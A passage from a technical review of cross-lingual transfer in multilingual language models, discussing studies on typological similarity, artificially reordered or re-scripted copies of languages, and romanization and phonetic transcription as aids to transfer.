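The best source language can differ even between stages of a single task. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2024), in *Event Extraction in Basque*, studied a task with three steps. In *Anna married Jon in Bilbao*, a model must find the entities (*Anna*, *Jon*, *Bilbao*), the word that signals an event (*married*), and the event's arguments (who married, and where). They fine-tuned XLM-R in eight languages with roughly equal numbers of examples and tested it in Basque. English was the best source for entities,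 with an F1 of 59.7, and Korean was the worst, with 46.7. Korean was the best source for arguments, but its F1 was only 15.0, barely ahead of Turkish (14.8) and English (13.9).

The team then ran a regression on 72 language pairs to test the effect of a match in script, morphology, word order, grammatical marking of subjects and objects, or location. Script had the largest influence overall. Morphology mattered for finding entities and events, and word order for finding arguments. This is plausible, since finding entities and events depends on recognizing words, while finding arguments depends on working out who did what.

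The nine languages provide only weak evidence for separating the effects of morphology and word order. Zubillaga and colleagues classed English, Spanish, Portuguese and Polish as fusional and SVO, and Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Basque as agglutinative and SOV. Any two of these eight languages either share both features or differ in both. Hindi is fusional and SOV, so the two estimates differ only because of the pairs that include it. The script variable is also crude. It only distinguishes Latin from non-Latin, so Hindi, Japanese and Korean count as sharing a script. Its coefficient partly measures the difference between these three Asian languages and the six from Europe and Turkey.

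Some disagreements between studies probably come from their statistical methods. Philippy and colleagues describe two studies in which vocabulary overlap mattered more for tagging, parsing and name finding than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a third that found the opposite. The first two used decision trees, which can capture effects that level off or reverse, while the third used a form of linear regression, which can miss them.

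### Similarity measured inside the model

A researcher can measure how similarly a model represents two languages instead of consulting a grammar database. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (Xu, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared how mBERT represents grammatical relations, such as subject and object, in 24 languages. The differences agreed closely with those that linguists describe, and larger differences were correlated with worse zero-shot transfer.

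Idris and colleagues tested five such measures on 12 African languages, all but one written in the Latin script, which keeps script nearly constant. They fine-tuned three models for name finding, part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis, 816 runs in all. One of the best measures, the cosine gap, uses translated sentences:

cosine gap = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of all sentence pairs

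A large gap means that the model places a sentence nearer to its translation than to unrelated sentences. The gap's rank correlation with transfer in name finding was higher than that of distance in the family tree in AfriBERTa (0.60 versus 0.27) and Serengeti (0.51 versus 0.40), but lower in AfroXLM-R (0.37 versus 0.43). For sentiment, only 2 of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. That test had 30 language pairs and used Twitter posts, while the similarities were computed from formal text.

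When Idris and colleagues pooled the name-finding results of the three models, the correlation became negative (−0.18). AfriBERTa had the largest cosine gaps and the lowest scores, so pooling hid the positive correlation within each model. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can affect any study that pools results from several models.

The cosine gap can help in choosing a source language, but it does little to show which property of the languages produced the similarity. Pretraining text, shared vocabulary and grammar could all bring two languages closer inside a model.

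### Translation quality after controls

In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested whether grammar still predicts translation quality when a regression also accounts for script and the amount of available text. They used Meta's translation system NLLB-200 and Tower+, a language model adapted for translation, without fine-tuning either. Each system translated from seven languages into 52. The researchers scored the output by how many character sequences it shared with a human translation, and estimated the amount of text in each target language from a large web collection.

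| Predictor | Coefficient, NLLB-200 | Coefficient, Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ officially supports the target | – | 15.2 |
| Same script | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| More web text in the target | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Target puts main words last | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| Target has more varied word forms | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.0 |
| Greater family distance | −1.2 | 0.0 (not significant) |

In both systems, translations were worse into languages that tend to put the main word of a phrase last, as Japanese does with its verbs, even after controlling for script and data. More varied word forms, a rough sign of rich morphology, predicted worse translation only in Tower+. Hirak and colleagues write that typology "drives" quality, but a regression by itself shows only an association.

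The analysis has 364 language pairs, but a target language has the same word order whichever language the text came from, so only 52 separate values support the effect of main words coming last. Treating all 364 pairs as independent overstates the statistical significance of that effect. The score may also be lower in some languages for reasons unrelated to translation quality, such as a script in which each character carries more information.

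### When fine-tuning teaches the format of the test

Most of the fine-tuning experiments above used encoder models with a few hundred million parameters. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) fine-tuned seven much larger next-word models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. It then tested the models in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). Arabic and its relatives build many words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants, so the Semitic languages should have gained most if relatedness helped.

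OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models improved greatly in every language, while the other five models hardly changed. The table shows results for the larger GPT-OSS model, which has 120 billion parameters. The last column shows its results without fine-tuning, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Language | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Arabic | Reasoning, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
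| Hebrew | 41% | 85% | 88% |
| Maltese | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Amharic | 30% | 52% | 61% |
| Japanese | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| Korean | 56% | 88% | 91% |
| French | 58% | 91% | 96% |

Fine-tuning on Arabic raised the model's French score by 33 points, which language family cannot explain. The test took the digit from 1 to 4 to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Reasoning produced similar gains without training on Arabic, so Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the model could already understand the passages and that fine-tuning mostly taught it to answer in this format. If so, researchers who tested only Hebrew and Maltese would have mistaken the gains for transfer between related languages.

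After a regression adjustment for the score before fine-tuning, the Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. This does not show that relatedness hurts, because the adjustment treats low starting scores alike whether the model does not know the format or does not know the language. Amharic reached only 52% even after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model knows little Amharic. This could account for part of the 8.2-point difference.

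The experiment is also weaker evidence about script than its conclusions imply. Ahmed and colleagues found no significant advantage for Hebrew, whose script, like that of Arabic, mainly represents consonants. But Hebrew has its own letters, and none of the six test languages uses the Arabic script, so the study could not test whether sharing a script helps. It used only one kind of test and 100 questions per language. Ahmed and colleagues accept that Semitic languages might help one another in tasks that depend on word structure, such as producing inflected forms.

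### Why a correlation cannot name the cause

Language family, script and amount of text usually vary together, so a regression can separate their effects only through the language pairs where they don't. Bulgarian and Japanese both use a different script from English, but only Bulgarian is related to English, so a difference in transfer from English to the two languages may reflect family as well as word order.

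A control for the amount of text may also be inadequate, because developers rarely publish how much text in each language went into a model, and researchers use an estimate instead. Suppose that scores depend only on the true amount of text, and rise by a points for each standard deviation of it. Some grammatical feature has no effect on scores, but has a correlation of r with the amount of text. The researcher's estimate of the amount contains random error with variance v, where the true amount has variance 1. A regression on the estimate and the feature will then tend to give:

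coefficient of the feature = a × r × v / (1 + v − r²)

With a = 10, r = −0.4 and v = 0.5, the feature appears to lower the score by about 1.5 points per standard deviation, although it has no effect. This false effect disappears only if the amount of text is estimated perfectly or is unrelated to the feature. Adding language pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

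## Altered copies of real languages: word order, syntax and vocabulary

No two real languages differ only in word order, but researchers can create a pair that does by copying a large text and changing one property of the copy by rule. They then train a model on the original and the copy as if they were two languages. If transfer between them is poor, the change is the likely cause, since everything else is the same.

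### How to make an altered language

In the sentence *the dog chased the black cat into the garden*, a parser separates *the dog* from *chased the black cat into the garden*, then divides those phrases further. A second program can reorder the phrases or the words inside them. It can also ignore the parse and shuffle all the words, or keep the word order and replace the characters.

| Change | Result |
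|---|---|
| None | the dog chased the black cat into the garden |
| Object before verb | the dog the black cat chased into the garden |
| Postposition instead of preposition | the dog chased the black cat the garden into |
| Adjective after noun | the dog chased the cat black into the garden |
| Reversal | garden the into cat black the chased dog the |
| Shuffle that keeps phrases together | chased into garden the black the cat the dog |
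| Shuffle of all words | the garden chased black the into dog the cat |
| New characters | uif eph dibtfe uif cmbdl dbu joup uif hbsefo |

In the last row, every letter has moved one place along the alphabet. Real experiments move the characters much further, to codes that no other language in the training text uses. The tokenizer then finds no tokens in common, although the two languages have the same grammar and the same word frequencies. (Romanization does the opposite, since it gives a language letters that the model already knows.)

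Some researchers imitate the grammar of a whole language instead of applying a single rule. Their program samples a new order for the words attached to each noun and verb, using probabilities from a language such as French. *Black cat* then usually becomes *cat black* but occasionally stays the same.

The model pretrains on the original and the copy mixed together. Researchers then fine-tune it on labelled sentences in the original language and test it on altered sentences, moving each word's label along with the word. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, compared the result with a ceiling:

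transfer gap = score on the copy after fine-tuning on the original − score on the copy after fine-tuning on the copy

A gap of zero means that labelled examples in the original language were as useful as those in the copy. For English with new characters, the two scores on the inference task (judging whether one sentence follows from another) were 74.1 and 75.8, a gap of −1.7.

### New characters, same order

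K, Wang and colleagues (2019, *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*) used this method to test whether transfer depends on shared tokens. They pretrained BERT models on pairs of languages, with up to 1 GB of Wikipedia text per language, then repeated the training with English rewritten in new characters. Natural language inference accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi. In named entity recognition, only the Russian score fell significantly, from an F1 of 57.1 to 54.2.

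Deshpande and colleagues found the same with smaller models and more languages. They made copies of English, French, Hindi and Arabic, using 500 MB of Wikipedia text for each. When the copies used new characters, the average gap was −1.0 on inference, −1.9 on name finding and −0.4 on part-of-speech tagging. For models not pretrained on the copy, the gaps were −36.7, −82.6 and −95.0, so nearly all of the transfer came from pretraining on the two languages together.

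### Token overlap and word order together

Deshpande and colleagues also combined new characters with a new word order. These are the gaps for English:

| Change to the copy | Inference | Name finding | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New characters | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| French-style order | −1.8 | −7.8 | −0.9 |
| French-style order and new characters | −5.7 | −14.2 | −2.0 |
| Reversal | −3.4 | −44.5 | −0.7 |
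| Reversal and new characters | −19.2 | −51.5 | −42.7 |
| Random order | −5.0 | −28.5 | −11.9 |
| Random order and new characters | −27.7 | −46.3 | −59.0 |

For tagging, new characters lowered the score by half a point and reversal by less than one, but together they lowered it by 43. A likely explanation is that the model needs either shared tokens or shared word order to match words across the two languages, and a reversed copy in new characters has neither. If the tokens are shared, the model can use what it learned from ordinary English, such as that *dog* is a noun, wherever the word stands in the sentence. If the order is the same, the model can learn that *eph* behaves like *dog* because the two words appear in corresponding places among corresponding neighbours.

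Philippy and colleagues use this interaction to explain why K and colleagues, who had only one pair with a different word order, saw so little effect of token overlap. The collapse does not occur with every difference in word order. In the table, French-style order with new characters lowers the inference score by only 5.7 points. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, gave every language its own vocabulary, and their models still transferred from English, scoring 72.5% on inference in Turkish and 69.5% in Hindi, compared with 78.1% in Spanish.

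Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well each model had matched the two vocabularies. For each token, they checked whether the nearest embedding in the other vocabulary belonged to its counterpart. The share of correct matches was 90% with new characters alone, 57% with French-style order as well, and below 0.2% with reversed or random order. This share had a rank correlation with the transfer gap of 0.94 on inference, 0.93 on name finding and 0.89 on tagging.

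Each of these correlations rests on six models, all trained on English. Two of the six failed at both matching and transfer, which by itself raises the correlation. The result is consistent with matched embeddings making transfer possible, but the alteration could also have damaged matching and transfer separately. Settling the question would require changing how well the embeddings match without changing the languages.

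### What a shuffle destroys

K and colleagues also shuffled text during pretraining, in both languages of each pair, by swapping a chosen share of token pairs in each sentence. With the largest share swapped, inference accuracy fell by 8.4 points in Spanish, 12.1 in Russian and 16.5 in Hindi, and the F1 for finding names in Hindi fell from 62.9 to 2.9. K and colleagues read this as evidence that similar word order helps transfer. However, Hindi lost the most accuracy even though its word order was already the least similar to English.

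This suggests that shuffling did harm in some other way, probably by destroying information. The nine words of the example sentence have 60,480 distinct orders, so restoring the original from a random one takes about 16 bits. A shuffle that keeps every phrase together has only 576 outcomes, or about 9 bits. A fixed rule such as "put the object before the verb" loses almost nothing, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. K and colleagues also fine-tuned on text in its normal order, a kind of text their models had not seen in pretraining.

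Chai and colleagues separated the two kinds of shuffle. They altered only the English text, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and tested on unaltered Spanish, Russian and Hindi. The retrieval task was to find a sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates by comparing the model's representations. Random guessing would score 33.3% on the inference task and 0.1% on retrieval.

| English text | Inference: Spanish | Russian | Hindi | Retrieval: Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
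|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Shuffled, phrases kept together | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| All words shuffled | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 |

Both shuffles reversed the order of about half of all word pairs, so the amount of movement does not explain the difference between them. For inference, the model needed the grouping of words into phrases, which Chai and colleagues call composition, but not the order of the phrases. A little composition was enough, since accuracy in Spanish was still 74.2% when they broke up three quarters of the phrases before shuffling.

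They conclude that phrase order contributes little to transfer. That holds for inference, but on retrieval, shuffling the phrases while keeping each one intact lowered scores by 29 points in Russian and 14 in Spanish.

### Reordering to a real pattern

Reordering words by a consistent rule imitates a real language best, because real languages order words consistently. Chai and colleagues applied three such rules to English, one at a time: object before verb, postpositions instead of prepositions, and adjective after noun. They trained each version with six target languages. On natural language inference, the 18 scores ranged from 0.2 points below to 1.1 points above those for unaltered English. Matching the target's word order does not seem to explain these small changes, because putting objects before verbs raised the score in Spanish, which has the opposite order.

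The changes to word order were also small. The verb rule reversed the order of 3.0% of word pairs, the postposition rule 4.3% and the adjective rule 0.5%. The verb rule applied only to verb phrases with exactly two parts, so it would change *chased the cat* but not *chased the cat into the garden*. Japanese differs from English much more than this altered English does.

Sentence retrieval gives a different picture. The table shows how many points each rule added or removed.

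| Target language | Basic order | English with object before verb | English with postpositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | object–verb, postpositions | +6.3 | +4.4 |
| Turkish | object–verb, postpositions | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| Russian | verb–object, prepositions | −4.5 | −8.0 |
| Spanish | verb–object, prepositions | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Thai | verb–object, prepositions | −5.3 | −8.1 |
| Vietnamese | verb–object, prepositions | −7.3 | −3.3 |

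In all 12 cases, retrieval improved when the rule brought English closer to the target language and worsened when it moved English away. The adjective rule, which hardly changed the text, showed no such pattern. Chai and colleagues warn that retrieval scores are unstable, and the 12 cases are not independent, since the same two languages have both object–verb order and postpositions. Even so, this is better evidence for an effect of word order than their conclusion suggests, and it comes from changing about one word pair in 30.

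Deshpande and colleagues reordered more of each sentence. They put English into French word order, and French, Hindi and Arabic into English word order, while keeping the tokens shared. The average gap was −0.9 on natural language inference, −4.4 on part-of-speech tagging and −14.6 on named-entity recognition. With random word order, the gaps were −3.6, −11.2 and −26.3. Philippy and colleagues conclude that studies based on random or reversed word order probably overstate how much syntax matters, because no natural language differs from another in that way.

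Parser errors add noise to all of these experiments. Chai and colleagues altered English partly because it has the best parsers. In the other study, the tagging gap was −10.0 for Arabic and −0.9 for English, and parsing errors in Arabic may account for some of that difference.

### Reversal

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, found that reversing the word order of one language made a model's representations of the two languages much harder to match, even though reversal keeps neighbouring words together and loses no information. They trained a model with fewer than a million parameters on 228,000 words from the New Testament and a copy of that text with new token numbers. They then measured how accurately the model's representations of words and sentences could be matched to their counterparts in the other language. The average accuracy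 was 0.70 when the copy kept the English order and 0.01 when the copy was reversed.

Dufter and Schütze suspect that the problem with reversed copies comes from how BERT records position. The model learns a separate embedding for each position in the sentence. In a reversed copy, the first word of a nine-word sentence corresponds to the ninth word, but the first word of a 12-word sentence corresponds to the twelfth, so no fixed mapping between positions works for all sentences. They suggest that encoding the distance between words might avoid the problem. Most recent models do this, which is one reason to doubt that the result carries over to them.

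The effect was weaker at a larger scale. Dufter and Schütze pretrained a full-size BERT on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi. Reversing the German lowered accuracy on German natural language inference from 57% to 41%, a loss of about two thirds of the margin over guessing. Hindi and English scores hardly changed.

Deshpande and colleagues' results also show that generalizing from English is risky. With shared tokens, the tagging gap after reversal was −0.7 in English, −22.7 in French and −74.5 in Hindi.

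### Moving a finished English model

In the experiments above, the model learned both languages together from the start, but *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) studied sequential training. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked model pretrained on English, on altered versions of GLUE, a set of nine English tasks. In a second condition, they first continued pretraining the model on 15 million tokens of altered text, about 0.45% of its original training data. They also replaced its embeddings with random numbers, as happens when a developer gives a model a new vocabulary.

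The table shows two of the tasks. The grammar task is to judge whether an English sentence is acceptable. Its score is a correlation, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

| Altered English | Inference | After continued pretraining | Grammar | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| French-style order | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Japanese-style order | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
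| Reversal | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Random order | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Embeddings reset | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models largely recover from a new word order but not from a lost vocabulary. The claim about word order fits the results on inference much better than those on the grammar task, where even the realistic orders caused a large loss. The grammar task is an extreme case because it tests knowledge of the order that the alteration removed. The realistic orders are also only rough imitations of real languages. In the sample sentence that Wu and colleagues print, the French-style version moves the main verb, *unfolds*, to the end, which French would not do.

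The vocabulary finding seems to contradict K and colleagues' result, in which removing all token overlap lowered inference scores by at most 1.4 points. Differences in training explain most of the contradiction. K and colleagues' model learned both vocabularies from up to a gigabyte of text each, while the rest of its parameters were still changing. RoBERTa had to relearn every word from 15 million tokens or fewer, with the rest of the network already adapted to the old embeddings. The shared tokens also make changes in word order look less harmful in *Oolong* than they would be for a real new language, because RoBERTa could still use everything it had learned about each English word.

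### Easy to learn is not the same as easy to transfer to

Some recent studies use altered languages to test how easily a model learns one language on its own. Their results may differ from those on transfer. After training with a reversed copy, Dufter and Schütze's model predicted unseen text about as well as it did after training with a normal copy, but it could barely match the two languages.

In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained small next-word models from scratch on ten European languages, using 650,000 sentences of parliamentary speeches in each. They varied the word order with a formula from statistics:

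probability of an order = e^(−θd) / Z

Here d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ sets how strongly the probabilities are weighted towards the original order. The order *dog the chased black the cat into garden the* is three swaps from the original, so at θ = 1 it is e^−3, or about 0.05, times as probable as the original. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and at large negative values of θ the sentence comes out reversed.

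The team drew one order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so the shuffling added almost no randomness to the text. Prediction still got worse as the order became more irregular, and it was worst near θ = 0. Reversal made little difference. Part of the difficulty may come from the design, because the order depends on the sentence's length, which isn't available to a next-word model in advance.

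Mayer Martins and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of shuffling on languages with free word order, such as Czech, and its effect on languages such as English and French, even though word endings in the free-order languages show who did what. Vocabulary statistics predicted the results much better, including the share of the text made up by the most frequent words, sentence length, word length and the number of distinct words. The team predicted each language from the other nine and explained 97% of the variance overall. With only ten languages, all European, it is hard to say which of these closely related statistics matters.

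They also compared shuffling whole words with shuffling tokens. Token shuffling made prediction worse, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to split into more tokens. Shuffling tokens breaks words apart, so it damages morphology as well as word order. K and colleagues and Deshpande and colleagues both shuffled tokens, so some of the harm they measured may have come from broken words.

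In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) generated 192 artificial languages from a grammar with made-up words. The languages combine the six possible orders of subject, object and verb with five two-way choices, such as whether to use prepositions or postpositions. A left-branching choice puts the dependent part before the word it depends on, as Japanese does in *the garden into*, and a right-branching one puts it after. Left-branching languages were easier for small next-word models to predict. The position of relative clauses had the largest effect, and all 16 combinations with the clause before the noun were easier to predict than the 16 with the clause after it.

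On real languages, the same kind of model showed a different preference. Arzt and colleagues compared monolingual models of 68 languages by how many bits they needed to encode the same sentences in translation. With 5 MB of training text, SVO and SOV languages both needed 2.13 bits per English character. With 1 GB, SVO languages needed 1.32 and SOV languages 1.45. Arzt and colleagues attribute the SVO advantage to the training data, since most languages with plentiful, clean text are SVO. The reversal between artificial and real languages supports this explanation because it makes a built-in preference for SVO unlikely. However, they did not measure data quality directly, and controlling for morphology, resources and the mix of sources removed only about a fifth of the growth in the gap. Such a gap could lower zero-shot scores in SOV languages even where transfer works well.

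### A copy shares every meaning

All five transfer studies used masked models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Word order matters more directly for models that predict the next word, so these studies give little direct evidence about how it affects transfer in today's chatbots.

A second weakness is that, in most of these experiments, every sentence in the copy has an exact translation in the original, which real training text rarely provides. When Dufter and Schütze used one half of their Bible text for English and the other half for the copy, their score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. Part of that fall may be due to the smaller amount of text, since the model also predicted unseen text less well. Deshpande and colleagues kept the amount of text constant and changed only its source. With new characters and the same word order, the average gap on name finding was −1.9 for exact copies,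 −4.9 when the copy came from different Wikipedia articles, and −22.0 when it came from general web text. The gap for web text is larger than the one they found for realistic reordering, even though the copy and the original had the same grammar.

Even with different articles, each word in a copy still matches exactly one word in the original. Real languages don't match this neatly. German, for example, has two verbs for *know*, *wissen* for facts and *kennen* for people, and replacing characters can't reproduce this kind of mismatch. The altered languages therefore probably make transfer look easier than it is between real languages, and Chai and colleagues' design, which pairs an altered source with a real target, is the better guide to how much a given change of order would matter.

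## The same language in different scripts

When K and colleagues and Deshpande and colleagues rewrote a language in new characters, transfer hardly changed. But their tokenizers had learned the new characters from as much text as the old ones, whereas real scripts rarely have equal amounts of training text. Other researchers have tested real scripts by converting text from one writing system to another without changing the language. They usually romanize the text or transcribe it into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), whose symbols stand for sounds.

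### Characters, shared tokens and coverage

In this research, a difference in script can mean three things. The first is that the characters differ. This alone can't matter much, because a model receives token numbers, not the shapes of letters. If a program replaced each Devanagari letter in a Hindi corpus with its own unused character, a new tokenizer that started from single characters would make the same merges as before, and the model would receive the same sequences with different token numbers.

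Languages written in different scripts share few tokens. Hindi किताब and Urdu کتاب are the same word, *kitāb* ("book"), but they share no characters, so the model learns a separate embedding for each.

A tokenizer may also cover a script poorly. If it was trained on little text in that script, it splits words in that script into many short pieces. Some tokenizers replace each word in an unfamiliar script with the same "unknown" token, so the model can't tell these words apart.

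Experiments on Amharic show how much a tokenizer's coverage of a script can matter. *Unknown Script* (Tufa, Markov and Vossen, 2024) fine-tuned six pretrained models on 1,750 labelled Amharic sentences per task, once in Fidel, the Amharic script, and once in Latin letters. In part-of-speech tagging, romanization raised the English BERT's F1 from 0.24 to 0.82 and mBERT's from 0.23 to 0.84. RoBERTa, also an English model, has a byte-level tokenizer that can represent any character, and it scored 0.82 in Fidel and 0.86 in Latin letters. A BERT pretrained on Arabic, which is related to Amharic, did no better than the English one.

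The six models differ in more than their tokenizers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. CANINE, a multilingual model that reads single characters and so has no gaps in coverage, scored 0.21 or less in both scripts.

### Pretraining in three forms of text

In the best-controlled comparison, *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) pretrained next-word models from scratch on four pairs of languages. English and Spanish share a script, while Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam are pairs of related languages written in different scripts. Each model learned all eight languages together from text in their native scripts, in IPA or in romanized form. The models had 467 million, 709 million or 1.03 billion parameters, and each form of text had its own 100,000-token tokenizer.

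The team then fine-tuned the models on all eight languages at once. The table gives average F1 scores for natural language inference and for intent classification, which means identifying what the user wants from a short request. The inference averages leave out Polish. The last column is for a model that was pretrained on native-script text and was trained on romanized text only during fine-tuning.

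| Model and task | Native | IPA | Romanized | Romanized only at fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, inference | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| Small, intent | 69.8 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| Medium, inference | 74.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| Medium, intent | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 58.5 |
| Large, inference | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Large, intent | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |

Romanized pretraining gave the best average in every row. All the models trained on the same 21.7 billion words, which came to 50 billion tokens as native text but only 33 billion as IPA or romanized text, mainly because the Indian scripts break into so many pieces. On a set of translated sentences, Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. Every model went through its corpus three times, so the native-text models processed about 50% more tokens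 and still scored lower. With equal numbers of tokens, the romanized models would have trained on more text, and their lead would probably have been larger.

The design does not separate the effect of shared tokens from that of coverage, because romanization improves both. Converting individual words does not seem to explain the whole gain, since the smallest model's English intent score rose from 75.6 to 79.9 even though the romanizer leaves English unchanged. English may have gained because seven other languages were now written in its letters. It may also have gained because the tokenizer no longer had to divide its vocabulary among six scripts.

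The paper's abstract says that the advantage over native text widens with scale, but the results vary by test. On choosing the right ending for a short story, with prompting and no fine-tuning, the romanized lead grew from 1.4 points in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest in English, and from 1.0 to 3.8 in Spanish. After fine-tuning on the eight pretraining languages, the lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.9 on inference and from 5.7 to 2.0 on intent. In Arabic, Bengali, Greek and French, which the models had not seen in pretraining, the romanized lead on intent grew from 5.9 points to 10.3 with no labelled examples in these languages. After fine-tuning in each language, the lead grew from 1.6 to 6.3 on inference but fell from 14.4 to 9.0 on intent. With labelled examples, larger models seem to do well in familiar languages in any script, while a new script remains an obstacle. Even the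 largest of these models is small by current standards, so the leads may not carry over to commercial models.

Romanization lowered scores in one case that the averages don't show. In the largest model, zero-shot intent scores rose from 3.6 to 31.2 in Bengali, whose script the native-text model had never seen, but fell from 15.7 to 13.3 in Arabic. Arabic shares most of its letters with Urdu, so the native-text model could use some of what it had learned.

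### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi and Urdu show most clearly what a script barrier does. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on only these two languages and tested transfer between them. On natural language inference, the F1 was 0.34 with native text, about chance for three possible answers. It rose to 0.51 with romanized text and 0.64 with IPA. On intent classification, the F1 was 0.03 with native text, 0.04 with romanized text and 0.40 with IPA.

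Romanization helped less than IPA because it left Hindi and Urdu with few tokens in common. Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels, so a romanizer that works letter by letter turns the Urdu word for "book" into something like *ktab* and the Hindi one into *kitaab*. A program that transcribes words into IPA can supply the missing vowel.

These figures are the best results from several runs and both directions of transfer, so they overstate performance for every form of text. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with mBERT's 91.1% on Hindi part-of-speech tagging after fine-tuning in Urdu. mBERT had learned from many more languages, it was trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next word, and tagging is a different task. The two studies do not show which of these differences allowed mBERT to transfer between the scripts.

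### Romanizing a finished model

Romanization would be much more convenient if developers could apply it to an existing model. The last column of the table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues tried this. The smallest model's Hindi intent score fell from 71.1 to 33.5, because the model had learned Hindi in Devanagari and the romanized spellings were unfamiliar. Its English score also fell, from 75.6 to 66.2, although the English text had not changed. This may be because a single fine-tuning run covered all eight languages.

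Earlier researchers found that romanizing at fine-tuning helps, but they started from models trained almost entirely on English. Zhang and colleagues saw the same benefit when they repeated the test with GPT-2, an English model. With the largest version they tested, the average intent score rose from 45.0 to 60.9, and the Malayalam score from 26.0 to 60.3. So romanizing at fine-tuning helps a model that has never learned the script but harms one that has.

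The languages the model already knows also matter. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting scripts, describes two cases from a 2021 study of mBERT. Rewriting Uyghur in Latin letters improved the results because it brought Uyghur closer to its relative Turkish, which mBERT had learned. Rewriting Mingrelian in Latin letters made the results worse because Mingrelian no longer shared a script with its relative Georgian.

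### Separating shared words from readable characters

A cipher can show how much of the benefit comes from tokenizer coverage alone. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) romanized the languages and then shifted their letters along the alphabet, by a different number of places for each language. All the languages then use the same letters, which the tokenizer covers, but related words no longer look alike.

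The experiment used 16 masked language models, each with 109 million parameters. One was pretrained for each combination of four forms of text (original script, IPA, romanized and cipher) and four sets of eight languages. The sets differed in how similar the languages were and whether they shared a script. The table gives results for the models pretrained on the set of related languages in several scripts, which includes French, Hindi, Urdu and Russian. The scores are averages over languages that were not used in pretraining, after fine-tuning on labelled examples in each.

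| Form of text | Name finding | Part-of-speech tagging | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 63.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Cipher | 67.7 | 87.7 | 61.4 |
| IPA | 67.9 | 87.6 | 61.6 |
| Romanized | 71.5 | 88.4 | 62.3 |

The cipher alone produced 93% of romanization's gain in tagging, 69% in inference and 54% in name finding. The gain in tagging therefore seems to come mostly from giving the tokenizer text it can process. Name finding also benefits from shared tokens, probably because names often keep their spelling across languages. For example, romanized Korean *kaenada* contains the *ada* of *Canada*, but the cipher removes that overlap.

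Romanization gave the best results on unseen languages in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and language set. It made little difference for languages the models had already learned. Jung and colleagues suggest that romanization works because it lets languages share long tokens. Sharing long tokens correlated with better scores, and sharing single characters with worse ones. This correlation could also arise because related languages share longer tokens and transfer well for other reasons. With another tokenizing method, the cipher scored higher than romanization on name finding for the languages in the table (70.1 against 65.8). The advantage of shared tokens may therefore depend on how the tokenizer builds its vocabulary.

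### Conflicting results on phonetic text

Zhang and colleagues found that IPA outperformed native text in most tests, but Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026), in *Phonemes to the Rescue*, found that it made little difference to accuracy. They trained 64 tokenizers, half on ordinary text and half on IPA, and compared them on 24 languages in 14 scripts. The IPA tokenizers produced fewer, longer tokens, and this difference was largest in scripts missing from the tokenizers' training text, such as Greek and Ethiopic. The researchers then pretrained four 240-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 18 of the languages. On natural language inference and paraphrase recognition, the IPA models scored about the same as those trained on ordinary text.

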